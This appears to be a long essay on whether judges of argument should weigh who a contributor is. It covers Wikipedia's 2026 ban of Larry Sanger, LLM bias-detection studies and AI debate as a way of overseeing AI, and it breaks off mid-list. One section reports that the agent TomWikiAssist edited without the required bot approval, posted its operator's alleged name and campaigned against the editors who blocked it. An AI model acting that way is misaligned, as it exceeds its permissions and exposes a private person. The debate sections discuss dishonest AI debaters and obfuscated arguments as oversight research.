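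Accusations of coordination can be tactics too. Someone who is losing an argument can always claim that the other side is organized, and the claim is difficult to disprove. The accused may contest the charge even after editors act on it. Bandler (2026) reports in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’* that editors banned Sanger in June 2026 for alleged canvassing, which he disputed. If a judge discounted every group of like-minded editors, their opponents could easily silence them. This would be most likely to happen when many people agreed because the evidence was clear.

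## Two exclusions in 2026: Wikipedia's co-founder and an AI agent

In June 2026, Wikipedia's editors banned Larry Sanger, who said they had punished him for his views. Three months earlier, an administrator had blocked an AI agent called TomWikiAssist, which complained in blog posts that editors had judged who it was rather than what it wrote. Both cases raise the question of how much weight any judge of argument should give to the identity of the person or program contributing.

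### How editors banned Sanger

Sanger left Wikipedia in 2002 and has criticized it for much of the time since, lately for what he considers left-wing bias. He has made only about 1,780 edits since leaving (Smallbones, 2026, *Is Larry Sanger the co-founder of Wikipedia?*). He returned in autumn 2025, hoping to reform the site, according to a New York Times article republished by the Indian newspaper DT Next (*Editing ban*).

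On Friday, June 19, 2026, Sanger asked the community to approve WikiProject Intellectual Diversity. A WikiProject is a group of editors who work together, usually on a subject such as chess or medicine, but this one would work on Wikipedia's rules. *WikiProject Intellectual Diversity*, a description on the Encyclosphere Project Wiki, the website of another Sanger project, lists the group's goals. The group wanted Wikipedia to accept more sources from "currently-disfavored" ideologies and religions, and to take no position on controversial issues. It also planned to monitor how administrators block people and whether the most powerful users can be identified. A program would search more than 90 policy pages and noticeboards every day for relevant discussions. According to the description, the group does "not instruct people what to say or how to vote."

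Sanger then told his roughly 90,000 followers on X that Wikipedians were debating whether to allow the project, and linked to the discussion. "Lots opposed. Also lots in favor," he wrote. When someone asked whether they could still join, he replied that if he answered, "the playground moms who rule Wikipedia might block me". 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’* reproduces both posts.

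An editor reported Sanger to the administrators' noticeboard for canvassing. Others there pointed to an Indian podcast on which, Bandler reports, Sanger had urged people who object to anti-Hindu bias to join Wikipedia and his project and "learn how to play the game".

Editors debated on the noticeboard whether to ban Sanger, and ScottishFinnishRadish closed the discussion by stating the consensus, much as in an RfC. ScottishFinnishRadish is a member of the Arbitration Committee but was not acting for it, and the Committee did not rule on the case. *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the closing statement, which found a "clear consensus" for a ban and general agreement that Sanger had canvassed outside the site and was "not here to constructively build the encyclopedia". Many editors also thought his actions amounted to calls for outing, or revealing an editor's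 personal information. Some had suggested milder sanctions to steer him toward articles and away from policy discussions, but these did not reach consensus.

Discussions of a ban are supposed to stay open for at least 72 hours. An administrator banned Sanger too early, the ban was lifted, and a second administrator reinstated it about ten hours later, after the 72 hours had passed. The mistake probably didn't change the result, but it gave Sanger a legitimate complaint about the procedure.

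### Was it enforcement or viewpoint exclusion?

Sanger told Bandler that he had recruited members for his project, which he says the rules allow, and had kept his followers informed. He said he never told them to "take my side or even to weigh in". He called the accusation of outing a "harmful lie". He thinks certain high-ranking Wikipedians should have to disclose who they are, but that nobody should expose them.

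The wording of Sanger's post supports him, since it mentions both sides and contains no request. But people who follow a prominent critic of Wikipedia are more likely than most to share his criticisms, and a link is enough for them to find the discussion. A neutral notice can sway the outcome if it goes to a one-sided audience. Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia administrator, also told 404 Media that they had warned Sanger about similar behavior two months earlier. The finding of canvassing therefore seems reasonable, although it rests on what Sanger posted and not on a count of the followers who joined the discussion.

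Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026), by the longtime editor Britta Gustafson, defends the ban. She argues that invitations outside Wikipedia select who takes part and keep other editors from seeing what is happening. She also says that trying to start the project did not by itself justify a ban.

The charge that Sanger was "not here" to build an encyclopedia is harder to separate from his opinions. Dariusz Jemielniak, an expert on Wikipedia's community, told The New York Times that when Sanger came back, "he wasn't editing, he just started to boss around". Sanger answers that reforming Wikipedia is a way of improving it. If editors count only work on articles, people who think the rules are biased can't show good faith by trying to change them. A volunteer quoted by 404 Media accused Sanger of making "baseless aspersions" about other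 editors and of trying to rewrite policies "to his political bent". The first accusation is about his conduct, but the second is at least partly about his views.

The New York Post's editorial board went beyond Sanger's complaint about his own case, taking the ban as evidence that factions of "fanatic editors" had gained control, especially over coverage of Israel (Bri and Smallbones, 2026, *Battle for a soul*). But Wikipedia has also sanctioned people on the other side of that conflict for organizing off the site, including the two editors whom the Arbitration Committee banned after reviewing the Discord dossier. A better test of bias would compare Sanger with an editor who had similar warnings and sent a similar link to a large audience, but whose views were popular on Wikipedia.

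The severity of the ban is more debatable than the finding of canvassing. In the comments under the article by Bri and colleagues, the editor Randy Kryn argued that a reprimand and a short ban would have been enough, and thought editors were punishing Sanger for what he might do later. Another editor, Thebiguglyalien, had voted for an indefinite sanction because of what they considered "credible threats to endanger Wikipedia and its individual editors".

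Outing is a serious danger. A third commenter noted that repressive governments have jailed editors whose identities were known. But proposing that administrators disclose their names is different from publishing the names, and the closing statement recorded outing as a concern of many editors, not as something Sanger had done. Keeping him out of policy discussions would have dealt with the canvassing more directly and shown whether he was willing to work on articles.

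Sanger complained that the process had "no dispassionate judge". Wikipedia's noticeboards aren't courts, but he has a point about impartiality. His project would have subjected administrators to more scrutiny, and administrators could take part in deciding whether to ban him. The rule against canvassing prevents one side from choosing the audience, but it doesn't make the people who regularly read an administrators' noticeboard representative of all editors, let alone of Wikipedia's readers.

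### TomWikiAssist

TomWikiAssist started editing in the first week of March 2026. It used Claude, a language model from Anthropic, and OpenClaw, software that lets a model carry out tasks on its own. It worked on articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting, including "Constitutional AI", "Scalable Oversight" and "Long Bets". The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes "Long Bets" as a competent summary that might pass a casual review but not an expert one.

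Volunteers who check new articles recognized the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on March 6. The agent then disclosed on its user page that it was an AI agent and added, "I take responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing of all content I add."

Anyone who wants to run a bot on Wikipedia needs approval first, and TomWikiAssist had none. An administrator called Chaotic Enby blocked it indefinitely. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* reports that the agent wrote to editors that it had chosen the topics itself and that no human had reviewed the individual edits beforehand. Wikipedia also had a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch, and Gizmodo points out that editors adopted a stricter rule later that month, after the block.

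A few days later, Chaotic Enby asked on the agent's talk page what it had been meant to do. Editors wanted to know who ran it and whether that person had told it to edit Wikipedia. The agent answered at length and posted its operator's alleged name. It later added a complaint citing Wikipedia's policies on civility, harassment and personal attacks. Among other things, it objected to an editor calling it a "clanker", a derogatory word for a robot, and claimed that asking who operated it was an attack on a private person. The block prevented it from filing the complaint at a noticeboard, so it asked an uninvolved editor to file it. It then lost access to its talk page too.

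In *The Interrogation*, a post on the agent's blog, TomWikiAssist (2026) called the block "fair" but objected that editors barely mentioned the edits. In another passage, quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, the agent complained of being "interrogated about whether I was real enough to have made those choices".

The questions were still relevant, because if a bot makes mistakes, editors need to know whether anyone is checking its work and who can stop it. The posts are weak evidence that the agent had developed a grievance on its own. Its operator later said he might have suggested that it write about the episode, according to Particle.news' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text*. One editor observed that Wikipedia would have to respond in much the same way to a human pretending to be an agent.

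An AI judge that rewarded policy links would rate the complaint highly, but the charge about the operator's privacy was weak because the agent itself had posted the operator's name. The charge of incivility deserved more attention, because insults make a discussion worse for everyone reading it, even if the target is a program. Neither charge was relevant to whether "Long Bets" was accurate, which someone would have had to determine by checking the article against its sources.

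### Wikipedia's rules on AI-written text

Wikipedia's editors began tightening the rules on AI-written text before the agent arrived. In August 2025 they allowed administrators to delete some unreviewed AI-written articles without the usual weeklong discussion. heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* lists leftover chatbot phrases, such as "Here is your article about", as one sign of such articles.

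On March 20, 2026, Wikipedia editors replaced the guideline on new articles with a much broader one on writing articles with large language models. Lebleu, the administrator who later warned Sanger, proposed the change. More than 40 editors discussed it and overwhelmingly supported it, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). The new guideline prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article text. Editors may still use them to suggest basic corrections to their own writing and, under a separate guideline, to translate. Because some people naturally write like a language model, the guideline requires evidence beyond writing style before anyone is sanctioned.

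Different rules apply to discussions. According to Wikipedia's information page on large language models, editors may cross out comments that are obviously AI-generated or hide them from immediate view. Someone who keeps posting such comments can be blocked for disruption. The page's reason is that Wikipedia makes decisions through communication between people, so a comment that doesn't represent an actual person's thoughts is not useful.

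Editors can still use a language model to check their grammar or translate unfamiliar words. A Spanish speaker who has spotted a problem with a source can get help explaining it in English. But someone who asks a chatbot to come up with objections and pastes them in breaks the rule, even if one of them is correct. Other editors may find it hard to tell these two people apart.

By June 2026, Wikipedia also had a procedure for cleaning up after people who had added a lot of AI-written text. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets editors undo a series of someone's edits without reviewing each one, under these conditions:

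- The person has been blocked for AI use, is inactive, or has disclosed the AI use and agreed to the cleanup. Otherwise, editors must reach a consensus at a noticeboard that presumptive removal is appropriate.
- If the person is still blocked, they have had time to appeal, usually about a week, and no appeal or discussion of the block is under way.
- The edits match the timing and pattern of others that were very likely AI-generated.

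If the person is the only significant contributor to an article, editors can propose deleting the whole article. After five days, an administrator checks the conditions and deletes the article if nobody has objected.

Anyone can restore the removed text by taking responsibility for it. They have to check the text and its sources closely, fix any problems and, if others object, win consensus for including it. For example, if editors remove 200 paragraphs and a historian recognizes one as accurate, the historian can check that paragraph and put it back before anyone has checked the other 199.

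### When the contributor should matter

The best argument for judging contributions by their source is that volunteers don't have time to check everything. "An AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day," Lebleu told Adair. If an agent added 100 paragraphs a day and each took 20 minutes to check, editors would need more than 33 hours to check one day's additions. Even if only ten contained serious errors, editors couldn't know which ten without checking them all.

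Editors have three options for each paragraph. Let $g$ be the chance that it is sound, $v$ the value of keeping a sound paragraph, $h$ the harm from keeping a bad one, and $c$ the cost of checking. If checking always gives the right answer, the average benefits are

$$\text{keep unread: } gv-(1-g)h \qquad \text{check: } gv-c \qquad \text{remove unread: } 0$$

Suppose $v$ is 10, $h$ is 100 and $c$ is 20, in any common unit. If 90 percent of a contributor's paragraphs are sound, the average benefit is −1 for keeping one unread and −11 for checking it, so removing it unread is best. If 99 percent are sound, keeping it unread is best, with an average benefit of 8.9. A contributor's record can therefore be a good reason to treat two equally plausible paragraphs differently.

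By the same reasoning, checking is better when a contribution could settle an important question. If $v$ and $h$ are both 1,000 and 90 percent of the contributor's claims are sound, checking the claim is worth 880, keeping it unread is worth 800, and removing it unread is still worth nothing. Checking also becomes more worthwhile as it takes less effort, so an AI judge that could check sources quickly and reliably would have much less excuse than a tired volunteer for rejecting text because of who wrote it.

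Accountability is another reason to consider the source. Human editors who misrepresent a book can lose a reputation they have spent years building, even if nobody knows their real names. TomWikiAssist's promise to take responsibility gave editors less assurance, because its operator might lose very little if the account were blocked. Everyone knew who Sanger was, but that didn't settle whether he had canvassed.

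Identity matters most when a judge is counting opinions and has to know how many are independent. Sanger's followers could have made his project look more popular among Wikipedians than it was, and one person with a language model could do the same by posting from fifty accounts.

The author's identity matters much less when anyone can check the argument. If an AI agent had exposed Tatzref's misleading claim about returned Jewish property, anyone who could read the cited book could have confirmed the error. If editors had hidden the comment because an AI wrote it, the claim would have stayed in the article longer.

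Judging by origin also leads to false accusations. In a forum thread, *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, someone who has edited Wikipedia for 16 years says they were wrongly accused of adding AI-generated text to an article they had mostly written, and that complaints to the Arbitration Committee and the Wikimedia Foundation have failed so far. The post gives too few details to judge the case, but mistakes like this are likely when people have to guess how a text was written.

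Knowing who someone is can bias a judge for or against them. The volunteer who criticized Sanger's political leanings also thought editors would have thrown out anybody else "long ago", which suggests that fame had protected him. His long campaign against Wikipedia may also have made editors less willing to accept a milder sanction. Hiding his name would have helped them assess his proposal, but not the charge of canvassing, which depended on who his followers were.

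In a debate between two AI systems, a rule against AI-written arguments would exclude every argument. The judge can still use a debater's record to decide what to check. If a debater has already misquoted two sources, the judge should check its third quotation more carefully but shouldn't exclude it unread, because it may be accurate and decide the question.

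## Tests of language models applying Wikipedia's rules

A judge that ignores who wrote a sentence has to decide from the sentence and the rules. Wikipedia's neutrality policy looks like an easy test of this for a language model, because the policy is public and detailed and most models have trained on Wikipedia. Researchers have tested models on the policy and have also asked them to predict the outcomes of the deletion debates and talk-page disputes described earlier.

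### Detecting biased wording

Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like an AI*, tested three models on sentences from the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus. Another group built the corpus from revisions made between 2004 and 2019 in which the editor cited neutrality. Each entry pairs the original sentence, which counts as biased, with the revised one, which counts as neutral. The corpus covers only wording, such as loaded adjectives, stereotypes, and phrases that make a claim sound more or less certain than it is. It leaves out due weight, so a model doesn't need to know the sources.

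The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI and Mistral-Medium from the French company Mistral. With each prompt, each model labeled 300 sentences, half of them biased. One prompt asked only whether a statement was neutral or biased. A second listed the main points of Wikipedia's policy, and a third focused on the kinds of wording found in the collection. The researchers tried each prompt with and without ten labeled examples.

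On average, the models were right 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. GPT-4 did best, at 61 percent. Giving the models Wikipedia's policy made no significant difference. The highest score, 64 percent, came from giving GPT-4 twenty examples with step-by-step explanations, but this was too close to the best ordinary prompt's 63 percent to count as an improvement.

The models also made different kinds of errors. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 called 83 percent of the sentences biased, while Mistral-Medium called too many neutral. GPT-4 made both mistakes about equally often. All three received the same sentences and prompts, so the difference came from the models. A forum that replaced GPT-3.5 with Mistral-Medium would get much more lenient moderation under the same written rules.

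The models did best when a sentence contained an obviously loaded word, such as "brilliant". They often missed subtler cases, such as a sentence saying that a bill "protects americans against discrimination". They also flagged loaded words that a sentence attributed to someone else. GPT-4 objected that a sentence stated an opinion as fact when it only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. Mistral-Medium made the same mistake with a sentence reporting that Iran's rulers had denounced neckties as a symbol of Western oppression.

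An AI judge that made this mistake would be easy to exploit in a debate. Debaters have to quote their opponents to answer them, so a debater who used inflammatory language could get the other side's reply struck for quoting it.

### Rewriting biased sentences

Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to rewrite 200 biased sentences, using four versions of the instructions. On average, it removed 79 percent of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but only 37 percent of the words it removed were ones the editors had removed too. GPT-4 made about 14 changes per sentence, compared with the editors' four, not counting common words such as "the". Editors mostly deleted words, while GPT-4 added more than it deleted.

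Telling GPT-4 to change as little as possible helped somewhat. With the simpler of the two prompting methods, the share of its deletions that matched the editors' rose from 37 to 47 percent, but it removed only 67 percent of the words the editors had removed, down from 77 percent.

Some of the extra changes did not improve the text. An editor had objected to the word "noted" in a caption mentioning "the noted photographer Mathew Brady". In one version, GPT-4 removed the word but added that Brady was "widely recognized for his contributions to photography". Two of the researchers checked 48 rewrites for invented facts and found none. The most common unnecessary additions were hedges and attempts to present both sides.

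Even so, readers preferred GPT-4's versions. The researchers recruited 147 people in the United States and showed them pairs of rewrites without saying which was the AI's. Participants judged GPT-4's more neutral about 70 percent of the time and more fluent 61 percent of the time. GPT-4 had also corrected grammar and style, so people may have mistaken smoother writing for more neutral writing.

Wikipedia's editors might have chosen differently. Those interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) said that language models often write in an overly positive or promotional tone, but they were talking about AI-written text in general, not rewrites of sentences that someone had already flagged.

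A moderator would often do better to suggest a rewrite than to strike a sentence, because striking it would remove the claim. But each extra change could alter the claim, so the author would have to check the new version.

### Newer models and longer prompts

The models in this study are old. Bayer and Bri point out in *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias* that OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Bias Detection on Wikipedia*, Ahamed, Wang and Matthews (2026) report a similar test they ran at Clarkson University with three of Anthropic's Claude models, one from the Claude 3 generation and two from Claude 4.5. They used 400 sentences from the same collection, about half of them biased, and four prompts of increasing length. The table shows the percentage of sentences that each model labeled correctly.

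| Model | Instruction only | With policy summary | With policy explained | With explanation and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 58.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.0 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.8 | 67.8 | 69.0 | 67.0 |

Sonnet 4.5 had both the best score and the worst. With a bare instruction, it called 378 of the 400 sentences neutral. Explaining the policy raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points but made no clear difference to the GPT models' accuracy.

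The policy may not account for all of this gain. The three longer prompts also told the model to act as an expert Wikipedia editor and to classify even slight violations as biased. Sonnet had been flagging almost nothing, so an instruction to be stricter could have helped even without the policy. The same prompts made Claude 3 Haiku too strict. Given the policy summary, it flagged about 350 of the 400 sentences.

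The 69 percent isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's 64 percent either. Ashkinaze and colleagues used editors' corrected sentences as neutral examples, and these may differ from the biased versions by a single word. Ahamed and colleagues took their neutral examples from a separate set of sentences, which may have been easier to recognize as neutral.

Sonnet's performance may also depend on the subject. It disagreed with the editors on 9 of 14 medical sentences but only 22 of 81 political ones. Medical writing might be harder to judge because it often sounds authoritative, but 14 sentences are too few to be sure.

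Newer models have since replaced all six and may well do better. How much better they need to be depends partly on how common biased contributions are.

### Why most flags could be wrong

About half the sentences in each study were biased. The share is probably much lower on a real forum, so most of a judge's flags could be false, as with accusations of secret coordination.

Suppose people post 1,000 contributions and 100 of them are biased. A judge that is right 64 percent of the time on both kinds correctly flags 64 of the biased ones. It also wrongly flags 36 percent of the 900 neutral ones, which is 324. So 324 of its 388 flags, or about 84 percent, are wrong. In general,

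$$\text{share of flags that are wrong} = \frac{(1-p)(1-a)}{(1-p)(1-a) + pa}$$

where $p$ is the share of contributions that are biased and $a$ is the judge's accuracy on each kind.

Sonnet 4.5 would do only slightly better. With its best prompt, it caught 68 percent of the biased sentences and flagged 30 percent of the neutral ones. At those rates, about 80 percent of its flags on the same forum would be wrong. A judge would need 90 percent accuracy for half of its flags to be right, and nearly 99 percent for nine in ten to be right.

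A more cautious judge makes fewer false accusations but misses more violations. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe a system that other researchers tested on the rules of nine Reddit forums. It cleared 92 percent of the acceptable posts but caught only 43 percent of the violations. If one post in ten broke the rules, 63 percent of the posts it flagged would be acceptable.

How much the false flags matter depends on whether a person reviews what the judge flags. If so, a judge with 64 percent accuracy can still save some work, because the reviewer finds 64 of the 100 biased contributions by reading 388 contributions instead of 1,000. If the judge removes whatever it flags, the forum loses 324 acceptable contributions.

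Flags might be more reliable in a debate between AI systems. Developers reward the debaters for winning, so the debaters may break the rules much more often than people on a forum do. If half of the debaters' statements broke the rules, only 36 percent of the same judge's flags would be wrong.

### Four AI judges compare two encyclopedias

Newer models have judged whole articles. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians from 145 countries who had served in government between 2016 and 2023. xAI's model Grok writes Grokipedia and reviews suggested edits to it. The company presents Grokipedia as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia.

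Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5 rated every article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favor. The prompt defined neutrality much as Wikipedia does.

All four models found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, although the gap was smallest for Grok. Overall, 39 percent of the ratings of Grokipedia's articles indicated some bias, compared with 30 percent for Wikipedia's.

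To see which politicians benefited, the researchers used experts' ratings of each party's positions. By the judges' ratings, Grokipedia was kinder to politicians from economically right-wing parties and harsher toward those whose parties support LGBT equality, while Wikipedia slightly favored politicians whose parties support LGBT equality. Party positions explained 22 percent of the variation in the ratings of Grokipedia's articles but only 6 percent for Wikipedia's.

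The judges differed greatly in strictness. Claude called 25 percent of all the articles neutral, while DeepSeek called 87 percent neutral. All four gave the same rating only 24 percent of the time, though their ratings were within one point 88 percent of the time. Claude also reported favorable bias far more often than unfavorable bias, while the others reported the two more evenly.

These figures don't show whether any judge was politically biased. The researchers combined the four judges' ratings when they analyzed ideology, so readers can't tell, for example, whether Claude rated articles that praised conservatives more harshly than Grok did. Other studies they cite place most leading models left of center but disagree about Grok.

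Vlahos and colleagues argue that the bias must be in the articles, because even Grok found it in its own encyclopedia. Grok's rating is good evidence against simple favoritism toward its own work. But the four models could share a bias, since companies train them on much of the same text. Length may also have affected the ratings. Earlier studies found Grokipedia's articles were much longer than Wikipedia's, and longer articles give a judge more chances to find a slanted sentence.

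The definition of neutrality in the prompt probably didn't determine the result. When the researchers removed it and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles, 86 percent of the ratings stayed the same. They didn't ask people to rate the articles, so nobody knows whether Claude was too strict or DeepSeek too lenient.

Agreement among models can't replace a check against expert judgment. Rogers and Zhang (2025), in *A bias towards neutrality?*, studied posts about the war in Ukraine on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. GPT-3.5 labeled many posts neutral that experts considered pro-Russian. The researchers then gave the posts to four other models, which largely agreed with one another but not with the experts. A panel of these models would have looked reliable but missed much of the propaganda.

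The audit's results may also partly reflect differences in style. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* describes models trained on editors' corrections as well suited to judging tone within Wikipedia. It advises against using them to compare Wikipedia with other sources without further testing, because they may mistake a different style for bias. The four judges were not specially trained on such corrections, but they might make the same mistake.

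### Predicting deletions

Developers can train a smaller model on thousands of past decisions instead of prompting a general one, and the smaller model has often done as well or better. *WiDe-analysis* (Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke, 2024) compared the two approaches on 18,528 deletion debates from January 2023 to July 2024. The models had to choose among eight outcomes, including deleting the article, keeping it, and merging it into another.

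RoBERTa-Large, a small model trained on these debates, was right 79 percent of the time, and GPT-4o, with a few examples in its prompt, was right 77 percent. Always predicting deletion would have been right 54 percent of the time.

The trained model's advantage was mostly on the rarer outcomes. The researchers also calculated F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model finds most cases of an outcome and is usually right when it predicts that outcome. Averaged over the eight outcomes, F1 was 0.58 for RoBERTa-Large and 0.45 for GPT-4o. Even RoBERTa-Large scored only 0.34 on debates that ended in no consensus, compared with 0.90 on deletions. Its overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how it handles close cases, where a judge would be most useful.

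Training may not require many examples. In *Wikipedia is Not a Dictionary, Delete!*, Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke (2025) trained another small model on 100 labeled debates, and it reached an F1 of 0.65 on English Wikipedia. They had not yet repeated this with other samples of 100, so a lucky choice of debates may have raised the score.

A model trained on one community's debates can also fail on another's. The researchers tested models on deletion debates at Wikidata, a database and sister project of Wikipedia. These debates had only two possible outcomes, keep and delete. A model trained on Wikipedia's debates had an F1 of 0.43 there, while one trained on Wikidata's own debates about the same kind of entry had 0.89.

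### Predicting escalation and personal attacks

*An LLM Feature-based Framework for Dialogue Constructiveness Assessment* tested models on 213 talk-page disputes, about half of which had escalated to mediation. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen escalated dispute as more likely to escalate than a randomly chosen one that hadn't. A coin toss would score 0.5. GPT-4o scored 0.644 with no examples and only 0.520 with twenty. A simple statistical model scored 0.708 using signs of politeness and collaboration, together with GPT-4's ratings of tactics and tone. Removing GPT-4's ratings lowered its score only to 0.706. Even a model that only counted words scored 0.679.

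GPT-4o did much better at predicting whether debates would end in keeping or deleting an article. It scored 0.909, about the same as the small trained model's 0.921.

GPT-4 also graded the quality of the arguments in each deletion debate from 0 to 10. These grades alone predicted the result barely better than chance, at 0.526, while features of style and tone scored 0.907. Style and tone, like vote counts, can therefore predict verdicts without any assessment of the arguments. A positive or negative tone probably reveals how someone voted. The grades' low score doesn't show that administrators ignored good arguments, because GPT-4 gave one grade to each whole discussion rather than grading each side.

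Predicting bad behavior is also much harder than recognizing it. *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) tested models on 4,188 conversations between Wikipedia editors, half of which ended in a personal attack or other offensive remark. BART, a small trained model, classified 95.5 percent of them correctly when it could see the whole conversation, but only 65.4 percent when it had to predict whether a hidden last message would be offensive. GPT-4o predicted an offensive message far too often, in 73.6 percent of conversations.

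Zhang and colleagues improved the forecasts by training a model to write five possible continuations of each conversation. A second model checked each continuation for an attack, and the majority result became the forecast. This method was 4 to 7 percentage points more accurate on the Wikipedia conversations than earlier methods and GPT-4o.

People seem to be better than models at telling when an argument will calm down. In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) showed nine volunteers Reddit conversations one comment at a time. The volunteers had to raise an alarm if they expected a personal attack, and otherwise let the conversation finish. In their second round, they raised false alarms in 15.6 percent of the peaceful conversations, compared with 36.2 percent for the best existing model. Their overall accuracy was about the same as the model's, because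 they also missed more attacks.

By the model's own estimates of tension, the volunteers raised alarms at lower levels than the model did, so general caution doesn't explain the difference. But they tended to wait when the tension was about to fall. Kim and colleagues then had the model simulate possible replies and wait if a recovery looked likely. This greatly reduced false alarms without making the model less accurate overall.

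A moderator could use such forecasts to decide which discussions to watch. Striking someone's contribution because of a forecast would be unfair, since it would punish them for an attack they hadn't made.

### Are editors' decisions the right standard?

Most of these tests count a model as wrong when it disagrees with what Wikipedia's editors did, but the editors may have been wrong. In the neutrality collection, each label comes from a single decision by one editor, and the model sees the sentence without the rest of the article. Experienced editors might disagree about many of these sentences.

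One article said that a clinic offering herbal medicine "can treat" many health conditions. A Wikipedia editor changed this to "treats", which sounds even more certain, and the test counts the new sentence as neutral. GPT-4 suggested "claims to treat". Ashkinaze and colleagues thought GPT-4 had arguably followed the neutrality policy more faithfully than the editor. A model that flagged the editor's version as biased would be marked wrong, even though it may have been right.

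Researchers don't agree on the standard either. In one of their prompts, Ahamed and colleagues give "claims to cure cancer" as an example of biased wording and recommend "is used to treat cancer". Someone following that advice would prefer the editor's kind of wording to GPT-4's.

Editors may also leave some bias in place on purpose. Bayer and Bri suggest that editors sometimes make only small changes to other people's writing to stay on good terms with them. If so, a sentence counted as neutral may still contain some bias, and some of GPT-4's extra changes may have been improvements. The 37 percent figure would then be too harsh on GPT-4.

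But the objection doesn't account for all the errors. GPT-3.5 and Mistral-Medium gave opposite labels to many of the same sentences, so at least one model was wrong each time. GPT-4's complaint about the Obama sentence was also wrong under the policy itself.

The objection also applies when a model agrees with editors, because it may be copying their mistakes and biases. In the neutrality tests, the models may even have seen the corrected sentences during training.

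A better test would give the same sentences to a panel of experienced editors, along with the full articles and their sources, and have each editor decide separately. Ashkinaze and colleagues agree that a panel would be the ideal comparison but note that such experts are hard to recruit. If the editors agreed with one another only 70 percent of the time, a model that matched them 69 percent of the time would be about as good as another editor, but if they agreed 95 percent of the time, it would be a poor judge.

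## Experiments with judges of debates between AI systems

Tests based on Wikipedia mostly show whether a model agrees with editors, who may be wrong. Researchers who study debate usually avoid this problem by choosing questions whose answers they already know. They can then check whether the judge picked the true answer, and whether a debater can win with a false one.

### Why refuting a lie might be easier than telling one

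In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. In their version, a person decides which of the two debaters gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, and the answer may differ between settings.

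In one of their examples, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to recognize the passport problem once Alice raises it, without having to think of it first. The debaters don't discuss beaches or prices, because they follow a single line of disagreement.

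A judge can settle a debate by checking a single line, even when the full answer is huge. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are really 168. She also has to say how many of them are below 500. Whatever she answers, her count for at least one half must be wrong. Bob picks a wrong half, Alice has to split it again, and after about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge then only has to check whether that number is prime.

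In general, Alice can win with perfect play if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

where $q$ is the question, $x_0$ is Alice's first statement, $x_1$ is Bob's reply, and $H$ is the judge's verdict. In words, Alice has an opening such that, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer, and so on until the judge agrees with her. Irving and colleagues show that a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent to point out errors, the same judge could settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check.

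The proof assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never makes a mistake on the final, simple question. Irving and colleagues worried that human judges would not be this reliable. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and they may lose track of a long debate even if they can follow each step. They may also resist a rule that keeps debates short by requiring a debater to refute only one of the opponent's arguments. If Bob makes one moving argument and one misleading one, Alice should win by exposing the misleading one, but a judge might still side with Bob.

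The 2018 experiment used a simple image classifier as its judge instead of a person. The classifier had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal. Unlike debaters who write text and can invent quotations, these debaters couldn't fake the evidence they showed the judge.

The proposal also called for judges to vote automatically against a debater caught in a lie, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). This lets a ruling on conduct decide the content, which Wikipedia's arbitrators avoid. The rule works if only the debater with the false answer ever lies. But if the judge mistakes an honest error by the other debater for a lie, the true answer loses.

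### Arguments too tangled to refute

A dishonest debater can also win by making an argument so complicated that nobody can find the flaw in time. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in earlier experiments. For example, an AI system might defend a faulty program by splitting the proof that it works into hundreds of difficult claims. Its opponent may be sure that one of them is false but run out of computing time before finding which one.

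Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the side making the complicated argument bears the cost:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
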